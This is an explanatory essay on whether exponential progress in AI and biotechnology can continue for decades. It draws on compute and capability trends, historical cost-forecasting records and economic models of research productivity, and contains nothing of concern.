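# Whether the rapid progress of AI and biotechnology can be sustained for decades

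## What the question asks and how progress is measured

Artificial intelligence and biotechnology have both improved exponentially on some measures. The research group Epoch AI estimates that developers have multiplied the computation used to train AI models by about 4.4 every year since 2010. The price of reading a human genome fell from around $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later. Forecasters in either field often assume that such rates will last for decades more, but whether they will cannot be predicted from past technologies alone. Chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years for half a century. Aircraft designers also raised speeds for half a century, but then speeds stopped rising. Airliners now cruise about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958, and the speed record for jet aircraft dates from 1976.

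A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The usual alternative is an S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. The two are hard to tell apart in advance because an S-curve looks exponential until quite late. In its simplest form, the logistic curve, a technology at level y with a limit L grows at the rate r(1 − y/L), where r is its initial growth rate. If it starts out doubling every two years, it takes about seven years to go from 1% to 10% of its limit. Its growth rate drops by less than a tenth over that time, a change that ordinary noise in the data would hide. About six years later, it reaches half its limit, its growth rate has halved, and only one doubling remains.

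The question is whether AI and biotechnology will run short of technical opportunities within the next few decades. A technical opportunity is a possible improvement that nobody has made yet and that would be worth the effort of finding. This is a more useful idea here than headroom, the factor by which a technology can still improve before it reaches a known limit, because limits can be commercial as well as physical. For example, airliners cruise at around 85% of the speed of sound, and drag climbs steeply just above that, so their headroom below the sound barrier is only about 1.2. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but it was expensive to run and airlines retired it in 2003.

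### Inputs, tools and outcomes

"Rapid progress" may refer to inputs (money, compute, researchers), tools (chips, AI models, DNA sequencers) or outcomes (work done, diseases treated). The same thing can fall into different categories for different companies. For example, a chip is a tool to the company that designs it but an input to the company that trains a model on it. The distinction still matters because fast growth at one level often doesn't lead to fast growth at the next.

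In biotechnology, the tools improved enormously while new drugs, the outcome most people care about, became more expensive to develop. Sequencing prices collapsed towards the end of a period, starting in 1950, in which the number of new drugs per unit of research spending halved about every nine years.

AI tools have recently improved without an increase in one input, the compute used per training run. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some that pushed the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) each. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Yet Grok 4 scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one number, while the Claude models that Epoch AI lists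 from February to July 2026 score between 152 and 162. A good part of a year's gains must therefore have come from something other than bigger training runs. This doesn't show that total compute stayed flat, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training also use a great deal of it.

Outcomes from AI are also uneven, because people adopt it at very different speeds even when a model improves everywhere at once. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

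### The measures

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, measures an input to AI progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The growth has come from using more chips at once, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth at 4.8-fold a year and attributes about a third of it to longer runs. It considers runs much longer than a year unlikely.

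Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute they need to reach a fixed level of capability. To estimate how it has changed, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public training dataset of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared their benchmark scores. They found that better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model design by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, nearly doubling each year. However, their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4's, and the gains may be different for frontier models.

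Pretraining loss is a closer measure of the quality of the tool. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the last is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The overall loss is the average over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models and argues that it is key to understanding the course of AI. Loss depends on the test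 text and the units, so different companies' figures cannot be compared directly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, measures what finished models can do. Its leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that ability had advanced by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method behind a similar index, which its researchers built from mathematics questions and scaled to match the ECI. They gave each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a steepness a, and chose the values so that the expression 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) best predicts which models answer which questions correctly. When the steepness is 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering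 it correctly, and three successive one-unit gains in ability raise that chance to 73%, 88% and 95%. Each gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on the index, exponential growth in the odds, or a flattening curve in the percentages.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Buyers of AI chips care more about performance per dollar, which Epoch AI finds has risen by 49% a year since 2023. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

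In biotechnology, the best-known measure is the cost of sequencing a genome, or reading one person's DNA. Sequencing is a tool, and lowering its cost does not by itself enable doctors to act on the results. A measure much closer to outcomes for patients is the number of new drugs regulators approve divided by companies' inflation-adjusted research spending. Its long decline is called Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. This measure counts a cure and a marginal improvement equally.

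### When the measures disagree

Judged by pretraining loss alone, OpenAI would have seemed stuck for years. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Capabilities rose a great deal in that time. Faisal reports losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

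The gap comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Improvement from pretraining had slowed, and reinforcement learning had become the main source of gains.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ECI did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. The acceleration in loss should be treated with caution because it rests on less than a year of models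 and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts this. Anthropic's loss curve also steepened in 2026, on different test data, which makes an artefact less likely.

Even measures of finished models can give different results. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four of them: the ECI, the mathematics index, a measure of how long a task models can complete half the time, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Progress had accelerated on three measures, but on WeirdML a single straight line fitted best. Those three focus heavily on programming and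 mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

That exercise also illustrates how little we can conclude from a few years of data. None of the eight candidate curves was an S-curve. Several that bend upwards did well, and the researchers could not pin down a growth rate. The candidates nearly coincide over six months but differ enormously over twenty years, and one of them, the hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

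### What "decades" does to a growth rate

Training compute grew 4.8-fold a year from 2020. Twenty more years at that rate would multiply it by 4.8²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹³. A quantity that doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, over the same period. Both trends are exponential, but their growth over 20 years differs by a factor of about 40 billion.

| Quantity | Recent or historical rate | Effect of twenty years at that rate |
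|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | × 4.8 a year | × 40 trillion |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | × 2.5 a year | × 90 million |
| AI chip performance per dollar | × 1.49 a year | × 2,900 |
| Transistors per chip | × 2 every two years | × 1,000 |
| New drugs per unit of research spending | ÷ 2 every nine years | ÷ 5 |

Small errors in an estimated growth rate compound over decades. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year. After twenty years, the high end of that range would give more than 3,000 times as much compute as the low end.

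Multiplying Grok 4's training run by the top row's 4 × 10¹³ gives 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run would occupy about 400 billion such data centres for a year. Even if chips gave 2,900 times as much computing per dollar by then, it would still cost as much as about 150 million of them. Growth of 4.8-fold a year will not last two decades on hardware resembling today's, and most of the growth so far has come from higher spending.

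Pretraining loss reaches a limit sooner, for a different reason. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761 on the company's own code. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero before the end of 2031. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, which no model can do with text it has never seen, so the recent pace on this measure has to end within five years, however AI develops. The ECI has no such limit, but twenty years at 14 points a year would add 280 points. That is about four times the distance between LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in early 2023, and Claude Fable 5, the top scorer of June 2026, and no existing benchmarks could measure a difference that large.

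A claim that progress can be "sustained" has to specify what is growing, how fast, and for how long. Otherwise, two people could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether progress was sustained. At its recent rate, training compute grows as much in five years as it would in almost 23 years under Moore's law. If that growth slowed tomorrow to the Moore's law rate of doubling every two years, AI companies would see this as a near halt, but a historian of technology might still count the next two decades among the fastest on record.

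Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that, through 2030, AI progress will slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. People have similarly divided views about the longer run in both AI and biotechnology. Some expect progress to continue at roughly its past rate because researchers will keep finding technical opportunities. Others expect it to slow as good ideas become harder to find and inputs run into limits. Still others expect it to speed up as AI does more of the research.

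## The case that progress will continue

Those who think progress will continue expect a new method to take over each time an old one nears its limit, so that a series of S-curves adds up to a long exponential. The best-known version of this argument comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept doubling through all four transitions, every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

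Kurzweil explains this with a feedback loop, in which engineers use the best existing computers to design better ones. In his model, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers (W), and W grows at a rate proportional to V. The growth of W is then proportional to W itself, so both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising. He also argues that exponential growth in technology need not run out of resources, as rabbits do when they have filled a new habitat, because technology depends mainly on knowledge and tools and produces more of both as it advances. He did not expect the physical limits of computation to matter before 2100.

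His forecasts have been half right. Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but the growth has not kept speeding up. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) put the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion for 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, or $35,000 a chip. At the speed of Nvidia's H100, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would take 20 such chips to match his estimate, at a cost of around $700,000. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently doubled about every 21 months, slower than the pace he reported in 2001.

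### Better instruments and many small gains

Kurzweil's loop operates mostly within computing. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2018), in *Building Taller Ladders*, describes a wider loop, in which technology gives scientists better instruments and their discoveries lead to new technology. Better microscopes made the germ theory of disease possible. X-ray crystallography revealed the structure of DNA and contributed to 29 other Nobel Prize-winning projects. The laser's inventors reportedly had no application in mind, but physicists later used lasers to cool samples to extremely low temperatures and to detect gravitational waves. The title is Mokyr's reply to economists who say that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. He argues that better tools let inventors reach the rest.

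If Mokyr is right, a field that looks exhausted can revive when a new tool arrives from outside it. That matters for biotechnology, which now draws on cheap sequencing and computing. In City Journal, Mokyr adds that competition between countries protects progress from local resistance, because a technology that one country restricts can move to another. But neither argument shows how fast progress will be. Scientists could keep getting better instruments while progress slowed to half its former speed, and Mokyr says that nobody can predict particular advances with any certainty.

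Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now leads AI at Microsoft, forecasts another thousandfold increase in "effective compute", which includes both hardware and gains in algorithmic efficiency, by the end of 2028 (*The Exponential Compute Ramp*, 2026). He argues that many improvements multiply together, so sceptics who point to a slowdown in one of them overlook their combined effect. In 2020, eight of Nvidia's V100 chips took 167 minutes to train a small language model called BERT. Three years later, eight H100s took 5.5 minutes, a 30-fold gain over a period in which Moore's law alone would have given about threefold. The additional gain came from faster memory, better connections between chips and lower-precision arithmetic, among other things. Over the same years, developers also used far more chips at once.

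Suleyman's forecast only extends existing trends. He cites research that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with the 4.8-fold yearly growth in training compute, that gives about 13.6-fold a year, or roughly 1,200-fold between his essay in April 2026 and the end of 2028. However, some of the gains behind these trends cannot be repeated. For example, developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones, and halving 4 bits twice more would leave a single bit. Suleyman also has a commercial interest in this forecast, since his employer, Microsoft, designs AI chips and is spending heavily on data centres.

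### What records of past costs show

All three authors picked their examples. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) took a more systematic approach in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using every suitable data series they could find. These covered 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. The researchers went back to many past dates, forecast each technology's cost from the data available at the time, and checked how far off the forecasts were.

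"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six forecasting rules. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, proposed for aircraft by Theodore Wright in 1936, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. They also found that computing hardware follows the same kind of curve as slower technologies, but with a steeper slope.

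Wright's law and Moore's law performed alike because production of almost every technology in the database had grown exponentially. When output grows by a constant percentage a year, costs that fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output also fall by a constant percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* confirmed that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. But their predictions differ greatly for an industry that stops growing. Suppose a factory has ten years' worth of output behind it and keeps producing the same amount each year. Its cumulative production will take ten years to double, then twenty, then forty. Under Wright's law its costs will fall more and more slowly, while under Moore's law they will keep falling at the same rate. The database doesn't show which is right, because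 output rarely fell much in any of these industries. For AI, this means that a trend in chip prices might not continue once chip sales stop growing rapidly.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated how reliable such forecasts are. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks have a permanent effect, so if cost falls more than expected one year, the expected path continues from the new, lower cost. Fitting a trend line would instead mean assuming that the cost returns to its old path.

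The size of the forecast error follows from this model. Let K² be the variance of each year's shock. A forecaster who estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes gets an estimate with variance K²/m. Projecting t years ahead multiplies any error in the drift by t, which adds t²K²/m to the variance of the forecast. The t new shocks over that period add tK², so the total is K²(t + t²/m). The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), an increase of about 12% when m is 20.

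With 20 years of data, the bracket comes to 5 + 25/20 = 6.25 for a five-year forecast and 20 + 400/20 = 40 for a twenty-year one. The variance is therefore 6.4 times as large and the typical error 2.5 times as large. Half of the twenty-year variance comes from not knowing the underlying rate of improvement. Solar panels, whose price fell by about 10% a year with a K of 0.15, show what this means in practice:

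| Solar-like technology, 20 years of data | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| t + t²/m | 6.25 | 40 |
| Central forecast (share of today's price) | 61% | 14% |
| Range of two standard deviations either way | 29% to 128% | 2% to 90% |

Farmer and Lafond checked the model against 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this would widen the twenty-year range in the table to between about 1% and 180% of today's price. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast.

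This is good evidence that improving technologies tend to keep improving for a decade or so, but forecasts for the fastest ones are less certain. K rises with the rate of improvement, though less than proportionally, so a technology that improves ten times as fast has a logarithmic error roughly five to eight times as large. DNA sequencing was the most extreme case in the dataset. Its cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year on average, and its K was 0.83, compared with 0.02 for American milk. Mokyr gives the price of a genome in 2015 as about $1,250. Had the average rate held for six more years, a genome would have cost about $8 in 2021, but it still cost hundreds of dollars. Even this miss is within two standard deviations of the forecast, because sequencing is so volatile that near-stagnation and spectacular progress are almost equally unsurprising under the model.

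### How recent forecasts have fared

AI offers a newer test, because several groups predicted when its growth would falter. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined OpenAI's finding that the compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. CSET calculated that at that rate, one model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the cost of computing halved every two years, this would happen only eleven months later. CSET expected a slowdown because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between processors.

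CSET was right that compute would stop doubling every 3.4 months. That rate is an 11.5-fold increase each year, and Epoch AI finds that compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over five years, the old rate would have multiplied compute by about 200,000, while the new one multiplied it by about 3,000.

But CSET also expected future progress to rest far more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage", and a fivefold increase every year is massive. It estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 chips running for a year and cost over $2 billion, which it thought a nation-state could afford. Three years later a private company, xAI, had 200,000 chips in one system that cost more than three times as much. The traffic jams did not stop systems from growing to this size from the 4,480 chips used for the largest model whose hardware CSET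 described. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while their cost and power use doubled every year. Developers kept up the pace by spending more, which only postponed the question CSET raised about budgets.

Other forecasters expected growth to level off and were more clearly wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander describes two cases in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). The World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's annual report, repeatedly projected that additions of solar power would flatten out, but they kept growing. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to data from the research group METR on the length of tasks AI models can complete. The team predicted a levelling off, but the next model exceeded their curve. Alexander concludes that even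 if every exponential ends, there is no particular reason for it to end just when someone analyses it. He chose these cases to make that point, so they do not show how often predictions of a slowdown come true.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Todd himself guessed in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026.

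Forecasts were furthest off in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. AI appears to have solved one of them in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that what leaders of AI companies promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The underestimates mostly concerned tools and revenue, and progress in tools can take much longer to change the wider economy.

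Todd attributes his early forecasting errors to doubt about whether a speed-up in 2024 would last. He and others often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one. Epoch AI's April 2026 test for acceleration supports the faster trend. On the three measures that had sped up, two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The broad conclusions held when the researchers prepared the data in four different ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main releases of three large companies. The fourth measure, WeirdML, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

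The faster trend has also continued since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put growth in the leading ECI score at 14 points a year. This fits the picture of successive S-curves quite well, because gains from pretraining slowed and reinforcement learning took over. Gains from pretraining then sped up again in 2026, which suggests that a method that seems exhausted can improve again without being replaced.

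### Objections and replies

A sceptic may say that people remember Moore's law because it lasted, and forget the trends that ended early. Nagy and colleagues reduced this problem by using all the data they could find, but they required at least ten unbroken years of it, which excludes technologies that were soon abandoned. Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over their whole history, including the years they then tested forecasts on. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data, so their results omit the error of an early forecast that nuclear power would steadily improve. They reply that the remaining 53 technologies also had breaks in trend, and that their measured errors include them. That is fair, but the true errors for a young technology are probably larger than the ones they measured.

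The records also provide very little evidence about forecasts that span several decades. Farmer and Lafond report that their results hardly change when they extend the longest horizon from 20 to 73 years. However, only one series in the dataset, the price of American milk, covers more than 40 years, so every test of a forecast beyond 34 years relies on that series.

Some exponential trends did end. Intel's processors went from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 760-fold increase in clock speed, and the fastest ones since have not doubled that. Aircraft speeds stopped rising too. People who expect progress to continue answer that users wanted computation rather than clock speed itself, and that engineers supplied it by making chips do many calculations at once. The processors that train today's AI models came out of that change. Mokyr makes a similar argument about aircraft in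 City Journal. He compares complaining that planes are no faster to complaining in 1890 that nobody had made horses run faster, and adds that instant communication has made distance matter less.

The reply that new technologies take over from stalled ones works better for chips than for planes. Parallel processors do the same job as faster ones for many purposes, including AI, and we can compare the growth in computing with earlier growth. But a video call cannot replace a plane for someone who needs to travel to Sydney. If an improvement in any technology could make up for one that stopped, no evidence could count against the claim that progress continues. The claim is testable only if the same measure applies to each successive S-curve, as speed per dollar did in Kurzweil's chart.

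The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that curves can stack up in this way but doubts that the next one will always arrive on time. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his essays, he argues that every current way of turning more compute into better AI needs exponentially growing inputs, so each can only last for a while. Developers may or may not find a new way before the old ones fade. He therefore expects the boost to AI from growing compute to shrink by about half. He thought reinforcement learning had room for perhaps two more tenfold increases in compute, and predicted a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. Neither the ECI nor pretraining loss shows the slight slowdown, but his main prediction is still open.

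Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how long it will take to find an advance as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a years has an a/(a + t) chance of lasting t more. If no equally important advance has appeared in the nine years since 2017, the rule gives a 25% chance of one within three more years and an even chance within nine. The essay adds that AI companies already have alternatives they would try quickly if current methods stalled, and that the number of researchers is growing fast. Both are reasons to expect a shorter wait. But the rule also gives a 31% chance that no such advance comes within twenty years, so if current methods stopped producing progress in 2030, there would be a sizeable chance of a slow decade or more.

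Forecasters underestimated AI progress over 18 months, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that it is about to stall, but much weaker evidence about where it will be in 2046. With two years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error nine times as large for a twenty-year forecast as for an 18-month one. Short records are also easy to misread. On Anthropic's own index, its Mythos model seemed to represent six months of progress in two. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this might be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

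Lindy's law gives a similar answer. The ECI's faster trend began in September 2024, so by this rule it has about a 10% chance of lasting another twenty years. Training compute has been growing since 2010, so the same rule puts the chance of its growth lasting that long at 44%. The 44% figure is far too high, because the rule ignores costs, and training runs that kept growing at the recent rate would become unaffordable long before the twenty years were up. For progress to continue, the next S-curve would have to come from something other than larger training runs.

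## The case that good ideas are running out

Moore's law held for decades, but each doubling of transistor density took more researchers than the one before. People who expect progress to slow think this pattern is normal. They argue that researchers make the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work, and progress stays steady only while the number of researchers keeps growing.

The idea that good ideas are running out is older than the data behind it. In 1969 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress in science and the arts was close to its end, partly because fields like his own had a limited number of big questions and had answered most of them. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, writing in 1978, expected science to continue, but thought that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of the effort spent, so scientists need exponentially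 growing resources to keep making them at a constant pace. In 1996 the journalist John Horgan argued that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries, such as evolution, relativity and the structure of DNA, and that their successors would mostly fill in details.

Economists have made similar arguments about living standards. In his 2011 book on stagnation, Tyler Cowen blamed America's slow growth on having eaten "all the low-hanging fruit", but he expected a recovery eventually. Robert Gordon, whom *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* quotes on "the death of innovation, the end of growth", is more pessimistic, arguing that electricity, running water and the car transformed daily life in a way that can happen only once. Rescher's claim is the easiest of all these to test, because it predicts how fast research effort has to grow.

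### Measuring the cost of progress

The best-known test of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. If ideas were not getting harder to find, this ratio would stay constant, and a team that raised crop yields by 2% a year in 1970 would still raise them by 2% a year today. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of such workers the money could have hired, so higher salaries don't count as more research.

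For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research of companies such as Intel, Samsung, TSMC and Texas Instruments. Transistor density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to the mid-2010s, doubling about every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold over that time, so by the end each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s.

The other fields followed a similar pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose at a fairly steady pace, but research on better seeds grew much faster, more than twentyfold for corn and soybeans on the narrowest measure. For cancer and heart disease, the researchers compared the years of life saved with the number of publications and clinical trials. Research productivity fell for heart disease and breast cancer. For cancer as a whole, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. New drugs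 also became more expensive to find, in line with Eroom's law.

*Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reports an estimate, based on total factor productivity, that research productivity across the US economy halves every 13 years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital used can't explain. Its growth rate has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has risen more than twentyfold. If that is right, America would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

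### The growth equation

Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains these results with a simple equation:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, for example the number of transistors on a chip of a given size, and dA/dt is how much it improves per year. L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%.

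The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ/A^β. When β is zero, as many earlier growth models assumed, the growth rate doesn't depend on the level of technology, and a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. When β is positive, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder. If β is 1, a constant number of researchers adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If β is above 1, even the absolute gains get smaller.

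The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while density grew by 35% a year. If λ is 1, β is 6.7 divided by 35, or about 0.19, which Jones rounds to 0.2. Each doubling of density then takes 2^0.19, or 1.14, times as much research as the previous one. Over the period's 22 or so doublings, this compounds to the 18-fold rise in effort.

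Jones puts β for the whole economy at about 3, again assuming that λ is 1. Across the technologies that Bloom and colleagues studied, β ranges from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. If research effort stopped growing, then by the equation, technology would improve by a factor of (1 + βgt)^(1/β) over the next t years, where g is the growth rate of technology when research effort stops growing.

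| | Chip density | Whole US economy |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.2 | 3 |
| Growth rate of technology | 35% a year | 1% a year |
| Research effort needed for each further doubling | × 1.15 | × 8 |
| Growth in effort needed for steady progress | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| Improvement over 20 years if effort grows at that rate | × 1,000 | × 1.22 |
| Improvement over 20 years if effort stays fixed | × 80 | × 1.17 |

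Each doubling takes much less additional research in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips double so often that the number of chip researchers still has to grow faster. Twenty more years of Moore's law would take about four times today's research effort. One industry might manage that by hiring people from others, but not every industry could do so at once. If chip research stopped growing, density would still improve about 80-fold in twenty years, though its growth rate would fall from 35% a year to about 15%. Progress would slow without stopping, but the equation includes no physical limit, so it would allow chips to improve forever.

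*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) focuses on the ratio λ/β, which determines how much technology eventually gains from more research. The ratio is about 5 for chips and one-third for the economy. Permanently doubling research effort would therefore eventually make chips 32 times as dense as they would otherwise be, but the economy's technology only 26% better. The ratio is more reliable than β alone because the data can't separate β from λ. If λ were 0.5, β would be 0.1 for chips and 1.5 for the economy, and the ratios would be the same.

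### Population and research effort

This extra research requires more researchers, but Jones points out that in the long run their number can't grow faster than the population, since at most everyone can become a researcher. In this model, long-run growth in income per person is therefore proportional to population growth.

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points of this to longer schooling, 0.2 to more people having jobs, 0.3 to better use of people's talents, 0.7 to the rising share of people who do research, and only 0.3 to population growth. If this is roughly right, most of the growth came from changes that can't go on forever. Americans can't keep adding a year of schooling every decade, for example, and schooling has been flat since the 1990s.

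How quickly growth would slow depends on β. Suppose technology is improving by 2% a year but population growth can support only 1%. Jones calculates that the growth rate would fall to 1.5% within 14 years if β is 3, but only after 203 years if β is 0.2.

A shrinking population would end growth. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year forever, all future research would add up to only 100 years of work at today's level. In the formula above, with a β of 3 and initial growth of 1%, that much research would never make technology more than 59% better than it is today. Chips would improve much more, because a β of 0.2 would allow another 15 doublings.

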